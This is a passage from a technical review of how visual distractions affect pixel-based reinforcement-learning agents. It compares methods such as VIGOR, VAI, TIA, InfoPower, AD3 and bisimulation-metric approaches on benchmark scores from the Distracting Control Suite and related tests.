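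These trained policies did worse because the scene looked unfamiliar, and it made no clear difference whether the distractions moved during the episode. SAC was more robust to new colours than QT-Opt was.

### Training with distractions

Training with distractions helped most when the distractions were backgrounds. QT-Opt with one crop, trained with four fully opaque backgrounds, kept 60% of its clean return when they were still pictures and 87% when they were videos. Stone and colleagues suggest that videos work better because they show the agent a new picture at every frame, while a still background shows it only one per episode.

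Training with camera changes helped less. At a scale of 0.2, where the best agents trained without distractions lost half their score, the same QT-Opt agent kept only 52–57% of its score after training with camera changes. Training with changed colours barely helped, partly because the agents already tolerated moderate colour changes.

As the number of training videos grew, returns on those videos fell, while returns on 30 unseen videos rose at first and then levelled off. With few training videos, an agent can apparently learn to cope with each background individually, much as the networks in the memorization experiments of Song and colleagues learned individual levels. Having more videos makes this harder and favours responses that carry over to new ones. But the levelling off suggests that adding still more videos would not have solved the problem for these agents.

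### Combined distractions

Stone and colleagues also combined all three distractions into a benchmark with two levels. The easy level uses a camera and colour scale of 0.1 and four background videos, and the medium level uses a scale of 0.2 and eight videos. The distractions were present both when agents trained and when they ran.

| Agent | Clean | Easy, static | Easy, dynamic | Medium, static | Medium, dynamic |
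|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 265 | 94 | 98 | 76 | 86 |
| SAC, one crop | 836 | 182 | 270 | 113 | 89 |
| SAC, two crops | 808 | 166 | 199 | 126 | 89 |
| QT-Opt | 372 | 149 | 118 | 109 | 87 |
| QT-Opt, one crop | 820 | 317 | 343 | 165 | 103 |
| QT-Opt, two crops | 801 | 299 | 265 | 170 | 102 |

The best agent lost more than half its return even on the easy level. SAC and QT-Opt with cropping performed about equally well in clean scenes, but QT-Opt was clearly ahead on the easy level, so clean scores did not predict the ranking there. The experiments don't show why QT-Opt did better.

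Cropping raised returns on the easy level, but mostly because it produced agents that were better even without distractions. With dynamic distractions, SAC kept 37% of its clean return without cropping and 32% with one crop, while QT-Opt kept 32% without cropping and 42% with one crop. These percentages are a rough guide at best, because the agents trained without cropping had low clean returns.

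To test whether the distractions interact, Stone and colleagues multiplied the shares of return that agents kept under each distraction alone. QT-Opt with one crop kept 80% under easy dynamic camera changes, 97% under colour changes and 87% with video backgrounds. If each distraction removed a fixed proportion of return regardless of the others, the agent would keep $0.80 \times 0.97 \times 0.87 = 68\%$ under all three, but it kept 42%. Agents kept less than the product in all 16 comparisons, which covered four agents, two difficulty levels, and static and dynamic distractions. The gap ranged from 2 to 32 percentage points and was larger with dynamic distractions.

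Adding the losses instead, as in the previous section's worked example, gives a less uniform result. In the case just described, the separate losses add up to 36 points out of 100 and the actual loss was 58, so the combination was still worse than expected. But for the same agent with medium static distractions, the separate losses add up to 97 points and the actual loss was 80. How strongly distractions appear to compound therefore depends partly on how one expects them to combine.

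One possible reason the distractions compound is that the agent has several ways to find its body in the image. It might rely on colour when the camera moves and on position when the colour changes, and fail when both happen at once. Stone and colleagues did not test this.

"The Distracting Control Suite" includes a blind agent, whose camera points away from the scene, to measure how much return is available without useful images. On the medium level with dynamic distractions, the sighted agents barely beat it. Combining distractions lowered scores below the product of their separate effects, which is more striking because this lower limit should have kept the scores above that product.

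### What the suite measures

A video background is a distractor in the strict sense, but not a placed object. A clip may show a person or an animal crossing the picture, but the experimenter does not control the figure's position or size, and the clip changes the whole background at once. The suite therefore cannot show whether an object near the target distracts an agent more than the same object far away. The number of videos does not help either, because it measures variety across episodes, not the number of objects in view.

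Recolouring fits the ordinary meaning of a distractor less well, because it changes the bodies that the agent controls or must reach. An agent that fails when its own arm turns green may have ignored every irrelevant object but lost track of the arm. Recolouring tests whether the agent can recognize task objects when their colours change, which is useful but different from ignoring irrelevant objects.

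Camera changes move everything in the image, including the task objects. In tasks with a fixed camera, such as cart-pole, the altered camera points at the agent's starting position, so the agent may move out of view. Some of the drop in performance could then come from missing information, as with occlusion.

An opaque floor would hide much of the video, so Stone and colleagues made the floor fully transparent for the reacher and 70% transparent for three other tasks. They kept it opaque for the walker and the cheetah, where the agent needs to see the ground. The table gives the returns of QT-Opt with one crop on the easy level with dynamic distractions.

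| Task | Floor | Clean | With distractions | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup | 70% transparent | 968 | 490 | 51% |
| Cart-pole | 70% transparent | 843 | 467 | 55% |
| Finger | 70% transparent | 953 | 393 | 41% |
| Reacher | Fully transparent | 969 | 428 | 44% |
| Cheetah | Opaque | 538 | 170 | 32% |
| Walker | Opaque | 648 | 109 | 17% |

The two tasks with an opaque floor kept the smallest share, even though the floor hides part of the video. The cheetah's average speed fell from about 5.4 to 1.7 metres per second. The visible area of the video therefore does not explain the differences between tasks, but the tasks also differ in their movements and cameras, so the table does not isolate the effect of the floor. In a related test, the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, the easy version keeps the ground and the hard version removes it, so the video fills the whole background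 (*StarWM*, 2026).

Scores on the suite have risen well above those of 2021. On the easy level with dynamic distractions, a world model (a learned model that predicts what follows from an action) by Freed and colleagues averages 701, about twice the best score in the original study. Later studies have also changed the settings, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which settings were used. *VIBR* (2023), for example, uses levels with 4, 8 and 50 videos and keeps separate sets for training and evaluation.

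### VIGOR and seven kinds of distraction

In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) followed up the 2021 experiment with clean training and distracted testing. They trained agents in clean versions of six control tasks and tested them under seven kinds of distraction, without further training. Five of the tasks are the same as in the 2021 study, and the sixth, a standing task for the walker, replaces ball-in-cup.

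The seven kinds of visual change are a new body colour, a new background colour, a video background, a shifted camera, a new light position, a new light colour and a light that circles the agent. Each has an easy and a hard version. The easy video covers only the sky, while the hard video also covers the ground. The camera shifts, without turning, by up to 0.08 units along each axis in the easy version and 0.15 in the hard one. The circling light moves 0.9 or 1.8 degrees per step. Scoring each kind separately makes failures easier to interpret than one combined score does, but none of the changes adds an object to the scene.

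VIGOR builds on TD-MPC2, an agent with a world model. TD-MPC2 encodes the image as a vector $z$, predicts how $z$ will change under different sequences of actions, and carries out the first action of the best sequence. An unfamiliar background can distort the starting vector, and the error can then grow as the model bases each new prediction on the previous one.

VIGOR's defence is to train the model to make the same predictions from altered and nearly unaltered images. It shifts every training image by a few pixels, a close relative of random cropping. In half of each training batch, it also blends the images half and half with unrelated photographs. The model then starts from this mixture of images and has to predict the vectors of later images that have only been shifted:

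$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dynamics}} = \big\lVert d(z^{\text{mixed}}_t, a_t) - \operatorname{sg}(z^{\text{shifted}}_{t+1}) \big\rVert^2.$$

The function $d$ predicts the next vector from the current vector and the action $a_t$. The stop-gradient operator, $\operatorname{sg}$, treats the target as fixed, so training moves the prediction towards it. The model repeats this over several steps, each time starting from its previous prediction, so the loss also penalizes errors that build up.

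Another loss compares the vectors for two versions of the same image, after scaling each to unit length:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{encoder}} = \left\lVert \frac{z^{\text{blended}}_t}{\lVert z^{\text{blended}}_t \rVert} - \operatorname{sg}\!\left(\frac{z^{\text{shifted}}_t}{\lVert z^{\text{shifted}}_t \rVert}\right) \right\rVert^2.$$

An encoder that gave every image the same vector would satisfy both losses perfectly, but it would make the rewards and returns impossible to predict, which TD-MPC2's other losses penalize. Together, the losses therefore push the agent to ignore the photographs while keeping the information it needs to predict rewards and returns.

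### VIGOR's scores by type of distraction

VIGOR scored 778 on average across all seven kinds of distraction, both difficulty levels and ten training runs, compared with 599 for unmodified TD-MPC2. The closest competitor, SRM, scored 752. SRM has no world model and trains on images with parts of their frequency spectrum removed. VIGOR's lead over SRM is only 3.4%, but their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap.

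The average combines very different scores for different kinds of distraction. Under the hard versions, TD-MPC2's normalized score, averaged over the middle half of the results, was about 0.32 with a new background colour, 0.32 with a new light colour and 0.05 with a video background. So a capable modern agent without specific protection against distraction still fails almost completely when a video replaces the background, as the 2021 agents did.

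VIGOR came first or close to first on every kind of distraction except video backgrounds. On the hard video backgrounds, SimGRL led with about 0.79. SimGRL, which also has no world model, blends unrelated pictures into all of its training images, not just half of them. Park and colleagues attribute its lead to this exposure to varied backgrounds. But SimGRL is not the better choice overall, since it averaged only 206 on the cheetah task across all distractions, compared with 462 for VIGOR.

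To see which parts of the method matter, the team removed them one at a time on the cart-pole and reacher tasks. The agent kept 89% of VIGOR's score without the dynamics loss, 93% without the encoder loss, and 76% without either. The split batch mattered more. Blending every shifted image with a photograph cut the score to 62%, and also leaving out the small shifts cut it to 48%, with results that varied widely between runs. Small shifts alone gave 83%, which suggests that cropping-style changes still help but do not provide enough variety.

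The dynamics loss mattered much more on robot-arm tasks from another simulator, Robosuite. On the two tasks where the team removed it, VIGOR kept only 46% of its score. Across all four robot-arm tasks tested, VIGOR averaged 132 and SRM 92. Each scene combines several visual changes, so these tests do not show which changes VIGOR handled better.

Park and colleagues conclude that VIGOR's robustness comes from its consistency losses, not from the choice of image alteration. When they replaced the blended photographs with random colour and texture filters, or with SRM's spectrum masking, both variants still did well on three tasks. But in their more detailed results, the version with random filters did much worse on video backgrounds, so the choice clearly matters for this kind of distraction. Blending in photographs is also fairly similar to the video test, so VIGOR trains with something close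 to a distracting environment, although it never trains in one.

Large camera changes remain an unsolved problem. In a separate test, Park and colleagues turned the camera at settings of 0.3 and 0.8, on nearly the same scale as Stone and colleagues. Every method's score dropped sharply, and none controlled the body reliably. The changes distorted the body's apparent shape, and in some cart-pole episodes the agent moved out of the picture.

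## Added objects and objects that resemble the agent or its target

A video changes the whole background at once, but much of what surrounds a real robot is separate objects, such as tools, cups and other robots. The most direct way to study their effect would be to test several agents with the same object placed behind the task scene in one condition and among the task objects in another. A literature search found no reinforcement-learning study with this design, though one may exist. The available evidence comes from tests with objects added to the background, blocks that look like the target and can cover it, and moving copies of the agent.

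*Reinforcement Learning of Active Vision for Manipulating Objects under Occlusions* (2018) comes nearest to testing foreground objects. An agent pushes an object towards a goal while distractors hide the object from the camera, which the agent can move to see around them. Learned camera movements helped with the occlusion and worked better than random ones, so extra viewpoints alone were not enough. A bonus of 0.25 for each step at which a detector could find the object did not help. Such a bonus risks teaching the agent to push the object to wherever it is most visible instead of towards the goal. The experiment compares scenes with and without distractors but does not move the same distractors into the background, so it cannot show whether any drop in performance comes from distraction or from the object being hidden.

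### Distracting objects on DeepMind Control

In *Unsupervised Visual Attention and Invariance for Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Lian and Yu (2021) added objects to five control tasks after training. They describe the objects as background distractions, so the test covers only background positions. Each score averages 10 training runs, with 100 random starting states for each.

The test compares four agents. SAC trains in clean scenes with no special protection. Domain randomisation trains SAC in scenes with random colours. PAD keeps adjusting its encoder at test time, for example by predicting its own actions from consecutive images. VAI, the team's own method, extracts the foreground from each image and passes only that to the policy.

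| Return with distracting objects | SAC | Domain randomisation | PAD | VAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, swing-up | 815 | 809 | 771 | 891 |
| Cart-pole, balance | 969 | 938 | 960 | 993 |
| Ball in cup | 177 | 331 | 545 | 956 |
| Finger, spin | 652 | 564 | 867 | 805 |
| Finger, turn | 302 | 165 | 347 | 389 |
| Average | 583 | 561 | 698 | 806 |

The harm depends heavily on the task. SAC balanced the pole almost perfectly but rarely kept the ball in the cup, perhaps because the ball is small and easy to confuse with something else. The same agents' returns without distractions aren't reported, so it is unclear how much of the low score on the turning task is due to the objects.

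Video backgrounds were harder overall, lowering the average score on the same five tasks to 453 for SAC, 539 for PAD and 654 for VAI. Ball-in-cup was an exception for SAC, which scored 393 with video and 177 with objects, but both scores varied widely between runs.

VAI has the best average with added objects, but an extra step may explain much of its lead. On the three cart-pole and ball-in-cup tasks, VAI first subtracts a running average of past images from the current one. A still object appears in every past image, so the subtraction largely erases it before the image reaches any network. VAI averaged 947 on these tasks and PAD averaged 759. On the two finger tasks, where VAI did not use the subtraction, it averaged 597 and PAD averaged 607. The results therefore don't show that foreground extraction alone handles added objects better than PAD does.

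### How VAI extracts the foreground

VAI treats whatever moves as the foreground. It learns from 5,000 steps that an agent recorded in the clean scene while acting at random, and it needs neither labels nor rewards. From these recordings it takes a source image $o_s$ and a target image $o_t$. A network places a set of keypoints on each image, and VAI draws a soft blob around every keypoint:

$$G(x) = \max_k \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - \mu_k \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

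The value $G$ is 1 at the keypoint positions $\mu_k$ and falls towards 0 further away, at a rate that $\sigma$ sets. VAI then tries to rebuild the target image from a mixture of features from both images:

$$\hat{\Phi} = (1 - G_s)(1 - G_t)\,\Phi(o_s) + G_t\,\Phi(o_t).$$

Here $\Phi$ extracts the features, and $G_s$ and $G_t$ are the blobs for the source and target images. The features come from the target image inside the target's blobs and from the source image outside all the blobs. The rebuilt picture can match the target only if the blobs cover everything that changed between the two images, so training pushes the keypoints onto the moving body.

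Some task-relevant objects do not move. In the reacher task, the arm's target stays in one place for the whole episode, so this procedure would class it as background. For half the image pairs in that task, Wang and colleagues therefore took the two images from different episodes, so that the target's position changed between them.

VAI uses a decoder to turn the features inside the blobs into an image of the foreground. Traces of the background remain because the decoder has stored them in its bias terms. VAI isolates these traces by running the decoder on an input of zeros, then subtracts them from the image. Thresholding the image then gives a mask that is 1 on the moving body and 0 elsewhere.

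Finally, VAI trains another network to find the same mask when the scene looks different. For this training, VAI fills the background with random colours, noise, boxes, and darkened copies of the foreground that serve as look-alikes. Only this network runs at test time, and the policy receives the image multiplied by the mask.

Most of VAI's improvement over SAC comes from the artificial clutter. In a simulated drawer-opening task with new table surfaces, VAI without the clutter succeeded in 18% of trials on wood and 13% on metal, no better than SAC's 18% and 35%. With the clutter, VAI succeeded in 94% and 98%.

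An object in front of the body could make VAI fail in several ways, none of which the team tested. If the object moves while VAI is learning, VAI will probably place keypoints on it and the mask will keep it in the image. If the object appears only at test time and covers the body, the mask can at best remove it, leaving a hole where the arm or ball should be. The artificial clutter stays in the background area, so the mask network never trains on covered bodies. The policy gets a little practice with them because it trains on images in which random coloured boxes stand in for missing parts.

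### Blocks that resemble the target

An agent's internal representation of a scene can include an object that looks like the target instead of the target itself. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* using simulated scenes they built, called ManyWorld. The agent must move a blue block to a translucent red sphere in a scene that also contains similar blocks of other colours. The blocks pass through one another, so distractors never physically get in the way, but they can still cover the target in the image, which is only 32 by 32 pixels.

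The team first tried Dreamer, an agent with a world model. Dreamer compresses each image into a short vector, learns to reproduce the image and predict the reward from that vector, and trains its policy on sequences that the model generates. In ManyWorld, it often reproduced a yellow distractor in place of the blue target. The reconstruction loss penalises errors in the distractor's and target's pixels equally, so it does not train the model to prioritise the target block.

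Fu and colleagues therefore added a second world model to absorb the distractors, and called the method Task Informed Abstractions (TIA). The first model, the task model, must predict the reward. The second, the distractor model, must hold no information about it. To enforce this, a small network learns to predict the reward from the distractor model's vector, while the distractor model trains to make those predictions fail. Each model produces its own image, and a learned mask $M$ blends the two:

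$$\hat{o} = M \odot \hat{o}^{\text{task}} + (1 - M) \odot \hat{o}^{\text{distractor}}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and training makes the blend $\hat{o}$ match the camera image. The yellow block's position helps rebuild the image but not predict the reward, so the distractor model can encode it instead of the task model. The blue block's position affects the reward, so it has to stay in the task model, whose vector is the policy's only input.

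This division can fail in two ways. The distractor model may learn nothing, so that the task model has to reconstruct everything and TIA becomes an ordinary Dreamer. An extra loss guards against this by training the distractor model to reconstruct the whole image alone, but if that loss is too strong, the distractor model also models the target. Fu and colleagues consider the risk greatest early in training, when a random policy earns rewards too sparse and noisy to show what matters for the task. The designer has to balance the extra loss against the reward penalty by hand. In ManyWorld, the weight on the reward penalty was 600 with one distractor and 150 with two.

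The team also tested the trained agents with three distractors, more than any agent had seen in training. ManyWorld returns are not on the 0-to-1,000 scale of the control tasks.

| Agent | Distractors in training | Return in training scenes | Return with three distractors | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 1 | 243 | 198 | 18% |
| Dreamer | 2 | 217 | 192 | 12% |
| TIA | 1 | 246 | 186 | 25% |
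| TIA | 2 | 246 | 233 | 5% |

With one distractor in training, TIA's second model made almost no difference. With two, Dreamer's return fell but TIA's did not. When a third block was added, only the TIA agents trained with two distractors kept this advantage. Those trained with one did slightly worse than Dreamer in the new scenes, although the gap is smaller than the spread between runs. TIA learns to ignore the kind of clutter it trains with, but it can't reliably ignore an additional object at test time. The scores also don't separate moments when a distractor covers the target from moments when it is only nearby.

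### Varying the likeness in small steps

Colour always identifies the target in ManyWorld. *Visual Bias in Simulated Users* (2026) makes the target gradually harder to distinguish from the distractor. The study's 247 agents activate the muscles of a simulated human arm to either point at a target or follow it with a fingertip. The images are grey and the distractor has the same shape as the target, so in the pointing task only brightness distinguishes a still distractor from the target.

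The closer the target and the other object were in brightness, the less often the agents pointed to the target successfully. At equal brightness, a single image does not reveal which object is the target, so failures there come from missing information rather than distraction. The intermediate cases are better evidence of distraction. The agents needed a larger difference in brightness to track the target than to point to it.

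When the distractor moved, the agents received a tenth of a second of images instead of a single image, and the distractor's brightness had almost no effect on pointing. The moving object distracted the agents far less than a still one, contrary to intuition, but here its movement was also a clue that it was not the target.

After training the agents, the experimenters changed the brightness values. The agents performed best when the order of brightness stayed the same, for example when the target remained darker than the distractor. They may have learned a rule such as "go to the darker object" instead of memorising a particular shade. Agents trained with black targets were the least robust to these changes.

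All these agents trained with the distractor present, so the lower success rates reflect impaired learning. Most settings had only one training run, and each pointing agent had only 20 test trials, so small differences between settings are weak evidence. The distractor's size and shape never changed. *Gaze on the Prize* trains agents among random clutter but reports results only for each cluttered task as a whole, which doesn't show whether objects near the target distract agents more than distant ones.

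### A copy of the agent in the background

A distractor can also resemble the agent. In 2022, *INFOrmation Prioritization through EmPOWERment in Visual Model-Based RL* introduced the InfoPower agent and tested it with a walker or cheetah moving in front of a shifted, prerecorded copy of its own body. In 2024, *AD3* ran a similar test on four tasks with a new agent, also called AD3. Both studies kept the copy in view throughout training and used four training runs.

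The two studies also tested agents against grey videos of driving cars. The table gives returns on the cheetah task, which both studies used. The DBC agent uses a bisimulation metric, a distance under which two states are close if they give similar rewards and lead to similar states. Denoised MDP has a world model that sorts parts of the scene by whether the agent controls them and whether they affect the reward.

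| Agent | InfoPower study: video | InfoPower study: copy | AD3 study: video | AD3 study: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBC | 277 | 78 | 45 | 96 |
| TIA | 579 | 115 | 432 | 474 |
| InfoPower | 572 | 207 | – | – |
| Dreamer | – | – | 151 | 540 |
| Denoised MDP | – | – | 215 | 521 |
| AD3 | – | – | 658 | 653 |

The studies differ on which distractor is worse. In the first, the copy was far more damaging than the video, even though the agents trained for a million steps with the copy and only 800,000 with the video. InfoPower's walker had a return of 980 in the clean scene, 972 with the video and 278 with the copy. In the second study, Dreamer did better with the copy than with the video on all four tasks.

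*AD3* offers an explanation for Dreamer's result. Dreamer encodes everything in the image, and a second body on an otherwise plain background adds much less to encode than a video does. The vector describes both bodies but still contains what the policy needs. This does not explain why TIA scored 115 in one study and 474 in the other. TIA's sensitivity to its loss weights may have contributed, and the recorded movements may also have differed, but neither study tested these possibilities. It is therefore unclear whether a copy generally distracts agents more than a video.

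### How InfoPower separates the body from its copy

Appearance can't separate two identical bodies, but control can, because only one of them responds to the agent's actions. InfoPower uses this by rewarding its encoder for information about those actions:

$$I(a_{t-1}; z_t \mid z_{t-1}) = H(a_{t-1} \mid z_{t-1}) - H(a_{t-1} \mid z_{t-1}, z_t).$$

The vectors $z_{t-1}$ and $z_t$ describe two consecutive images, $a_{t-1}$ is the action taken between them, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The difference is large when seeing both vectors makes it much easier to work out which action the agent took. The positions of the agent's own legs help identify the action, but those of the copy's legs don't, because the copy's legs swing in the same way whatever the agent does.

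InfoPower trains its encoder by contrastive learning instead of image reconstruction. The encoder learns to match each vector to the right image among many others, and the copy is as useful for this as the real body. The training objective therefore also requires the vector to reach a minimum combined score for how well it reveals the action, predicts the reward and predicts the next vector. Because the vector is short, information about the controlled body takes priority.

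The method needed both its action term and contrastive learning to reach its full score of 624 on a standing task with colour videos, a third of which contained a copy of the agent. It scored 480 without the action term, and 367 with the action term but no contrastive learning.

Action prediction works less well when the task involves more than the agent's body. Fu and colleagues point out that when an arm pushes an object, action prediction can easily capture the arm, but capturing the object is much harder. It also doesn't help against a distractor that responds to the agent. In *Policy-shaped prediction*, where the background follows the agent's actions, world models reproduced the background very well but blurred the agent or even replaced it with background.

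### How AD3 infers the copy's actions

AD3 gives the copy actions of its own. A network $G$ looks at two consecutive states and the agent's action, and outputs a code for whatever else happened. A second network, $F$, uses that code to predict the next state:

$$\hat{a}^{-}_t = G(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), \qquad \hat{s}_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t, \hat{a}^{-}_t).$$

The agent's action $a_t$ already accounts for the movement of the real body, so the code $\hat{a}^{-}_t$ only has to describe the movement of the copy. AD3 keeps the code very small so that $G$ cannot simply put the whole next state into it. In the tests with a copy, the code consists of four choices with four options each, or 256 possible codes.

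AD3 then trains two world models side by side, one conditioned on the agent's actions and the other on the inferred codes. The two models reconstruct the image together, but the policy uses only the action-conditioned model. Unlike TIA, AD3 does not need to penalize the distractor model for predicting the reward or train it to reconstruct the image on its own.

The team tested this idea by changing what drives the second model. With the copy's true actions, the two bodies separated almost perfectly. The inferred codes worked about as well and gave a higher return on the cheetah task. Without any actions, nearly everything stayed in the first model. When the agent's own actions drove both models, as in TIA, the contents swapped, so the first model lost the real body and the policy had little useful information.

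TIA's extra reconstruction loss can cause the same swap. It trains the distractor model to reproduce as much of the image as possible, which is reasonable when a video fills most of the image. But a copy of the agent takes up only about as much space as the agent, so the distractor model can easily reproduce both.

The agent's own action is an essential input to $G$. Removing it lowered AD3's return from 435 to 240 on a running task for the walker, with a copy of the walker present. Replacing the small code with another standard way of limiting information lowered the return to 245.

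*AD3* also combined the copy with a video. On the cheetah task, AD3 scored 642 after a million steps, close to its scores with either distractor alone. This result differs from the compounding losses in the Distracting Control Suite, but it covers only one agent on one task. On a walking task, the combination slowed learning, and AD3 scored only 486 after 500,000 steps. Training the code network on recordings with the video first, then adding another code network for the copy, raised that score to 748.

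The hardest version attached a second robot arm at the same point as the real one, so the robot appeared to have two arms. AD3 averaged 58, TIA 35 and Dreamer 7. For each method, the spread between results was larger than the average, so the ranking is uncertain, but Dreamer did not score well here as it had with a copied cheetah.

Most of these agents are now old, and more recent tests, including those by Park and colleagues, have mostly changed the whole scene. Freed and colleagues test their 2026 world model on unseen background videos, but they note that a condition their method relies on can fail when distractors obscure the agent's state, for example when background movement overlaps with the agent's own. A copy of the agent walking directly behind it could cause this overlap.

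## Comparing training objectives for agents without a world model

The reward is a single number per step, so many agents also train their encoder on a second objective. InfoPower, for example, trains its encoder to capture information about the agent's actions. The agents in this section use such objectives only to train the encoder. Some of them predict what will follow an action, but unlike agents with a world model, they don't plan with these predictions or train the policy on imagined sequences.

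### Predicting the reward and the next state

Let $z_t$ be the vector that the encoder produces from the image at step $t$. One small network, $\rho$, predicts the reward $r_t$ from this vector and the action $a_t$. Another, $p$, predicts the next vector:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} = \big(\rho(z_t, a_t) - r_t\big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{next}} = \big\lVert p(z_t, a_t) - \operatorname{sg}(z_{t+1}) \big\rVert^2.$$

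As in VIGOR, $\operatorname{sg}$ treats the target as fixed. The second objective is called latent self-prediction because the encoder itself produces the target. Both losses also adjust the encoder, so the vector comes to contain information that makes the predictions accurate.

For the arm that reaches for a ball, the agent needs the distance from hand to ball to predict the reward, and the joint angles and speeds to predict how that distance will change. The blue cube helps with neither prediction. If the cube jumps at random, storing its position makes the next vector harder to predict, so training favours leaving it out. But if the cube stands still, its position is perfectly predictable, and both losses can be equally low whether or not the vector includes it. These objectives are therefore better at keeping task information than at removing distractors.

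Tomar, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Representations for Pixel-Based Control*, added reward-prediction and self-prediction losses to SAC and tested this simple baseline on six control tasks with videos in the background. When they removed just the reward-prediction loss, the encoder collapsed, giving every image the same vector. Without just the self-prediction loss, returns fell only slightly on most tasks, with the largest drop on cart-pole.

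The agent without reward prediction still used the reward to train its estimate of $Q$. This was enough for it to learn well in scenes without distractors. Tomar and colleagues suggest that it fails with distractors because the estimates of $Q$ are very noisy early in training, while the immediate reward is a reliable target from the start.

Predicting the reward too directly can also hurt performance. Replacing the reward network with a purely linear one lowered returns considerably, though the encoder did not collapse. A walking robot's reward may depend only on how its centre of mass moves, but its policy needs every joint angle. A linear predictor may push the encoder to keep little beyond the centre of mass, while an extra layer lets it keep more.

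The baseline outperformed DBC, which adds a bisimulation metric to similar predictions, although the DBC scores came from an earlier publication and the two agents differ in other details. Replacing self-prediction with a contrastive version lowered returns, as did training the predictions to match $Q$. Random cropping helped mainly when the body was at the centre of the image, where a crop removes mostly background.

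These results depend on frequent rewards. If an agent receives no reward for a long time, the reward network can predict zero every time, and the encoder may collapse again. On the ball-in-cup task, where rewards are sparse, Tomar and colleagues got robust results by also training the agent to reproduce the robot on a black background. This method requires knowing which pixels belong to the robot, and identifying them is much of the original problem.

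### Contrastive learning and the coloured circles

Contrastive learning avoids collapse by making the encoder tell images apart. In one common form, the encoder must match each image to the one that really followed it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} = -\log \frac{\exp(z_t^{\top} W z_{t+1})}{\sum_j \exp(z_t^{\top} W z_j)}.$$

The matrix $W$ is learned, and the sum covers the true next image and several wrong ones. A collapsed encoder cannot pick out the right match, so it gets a high loss. But the encoder can use any feature that makes matching easier. If a red car drives through the background video, it will probably still be there in the next frame, so the encoder can match the two images by the car alone.

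The objective can also leave out something the agent needs. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* compares two contrastive objectives that differ only in whether they include the action:

$$I(z_{t+1}; z_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad I(z_{t+1}; z_t, a_t).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty that InfoPower also uses. In one version of the fruit-catching game, the agent controls a gripper that must be open to catch the fruit. A single action opens or closes the gripper, so when the agent acts at random, the current image does not help predict whether the gripper will be open at the next step. Storing the gripper's state therefore does not raise the first objective, but it does raise the second, because the action reveals what the gripper will do.

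The experimenters trained each encoder on 50,000 steps of random play, froze it, and then trained SAC on its vectors. They could recover the gripper's state from the action-free encoder's vectors no better than by chance, so the agent could at best move under the fruit and open or close the gripper at random. The encoder that included the action worked well in both versions of the game.

Putting ten coloured circles behind the game widened the gap between the encoders. SAC trained directly on these images also did poorly, so reward alone was not enough either. The study's explanation is that an encoder whose training objective does not require it to store the gripper or the fruit may store the circles instead. The experimenters measured the task information missing from the vectors but did not check whether the vectors contained the circles. The explanation is also incomplete for this experiment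 because the circles were redrawn at random at every step, so storing them would not help match one image to the next.

In another test, the circles bounced predictably around the screen, and the encoder that included the action still captured the fruit. But its objective rewards storing everything predictable, so with a more complex moving background, the encoder could fail to capture the fruit if the network has too little capacity.

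The paper proves that a vector that fully maximises the action-conditioned objective contains enough information to learn an optimal policy for any reward that depends only on the state. For the action-free objective, it gives a small counterexample in which the agent earns half the best possible return. Predicting the agent's actions, which is not a contrastive objective here, has the same weakness because the agent does not control the fruit. Adding reward prediction does not fully fix this weakness, since two states can give the same reward now but require different actions.

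### How a bisimulation metric ignores a distractor

A bisimulation metric defines which differences between observations matter. For two observations $x_1$ and $x_2$, the distance is

$$d(x_1, x_2) = \max_a \Big[\, \lvert R(x_1, a) - R(x_2, a) \rvert + \gamma\, W_d\big(P(\cdot \mid x_1, a),\, P(\cdot \mid x_2, a)\big) \Big].$$

The first term is the difference in immediate reward. The second compares the possible next observations after $x_1$ with those after $x_2$, using the Wasserstein distance $W_d$, which is the smallest average distance $d$ that can be achieved by pairing them. Since $d$ appears on both sides of the formula, one can compute it by starting with zero everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly until the values settle.

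Suppose the hand is already on the ball, and the cube is green in $x_1$ and blue in $x_2$. Pressing the ball earns a reward of 0.8 and resting earns 0.2, whatever the cube's colour. Neither action moves anything, but the cube changes colour at random. A green cube stays green with probability 0.7, and a blue cube turns green with probability 0.6. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and let $D$ be the unknown distance.

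The two distributions of next colours differ by only 0.1 in probability, so the best pairing has an average distance of $0.1D$. Both reward differences are zero, which gives

$$D = 0 + 0.9 \times 0.1D = 0.09D, \qquad \text{so } D = 0.$$

The distance between the images is zero, even though they may differ in hundreds of pixels. If the colour were relevant to the task, so that pressing earned 0.8 beside a green cube and 0.5 beside a blue one, the equation would be $D = 0.3 + 0.09D$, and the distance would be about 0.33.

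To use the metric, an agent trains its encoder so that the distance between two vectors matches an estimate of $d$. An encoder that matched the true distance perfectly would give both images in the example the same vector. Luo and colleagues prove the same for every exogenous distractor, meaning one that changes independently of the agent and the task.

The maximum over all actions is too hard to compute when actions are continuous torques, so the methods consider only the actions of the current policy, which weakens the guarantee. Suppose the policy presses beside a green cube and rests beside a blue one. The rewards now differ by 0.6, and the distance becomes $0.6/0.91$, or about 0.66. If the policy already responds to the cube's colour, training therefore encourages the encoder to keep that colour in its representation.

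Even an optimal policy can cause this problem. If two actions are equally good in the long run but give different immediate rewards, the policy may choose between them based on the cube's colour without losing any return. The estimates add further errors, because they use rewards collected by older versions of the policy and a learned model of what happens next.

### The 2025 comparison of metric methods

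Luo and colleagues compared five metric methods with two agents that use no metric, all built on SAC. DeepMDP, which uses reward prediction and self-prediction, is essentially the same as the baseline of Tomar and colleagues.

| Method | Metric | Reward prediction | Self-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No | No | No |
| DeepMDP | No | Yes | Yes |
| DBC | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DBC-normed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
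| MICo | Yes | No | No |
| RAP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SimSR | Yes | No | Yes |

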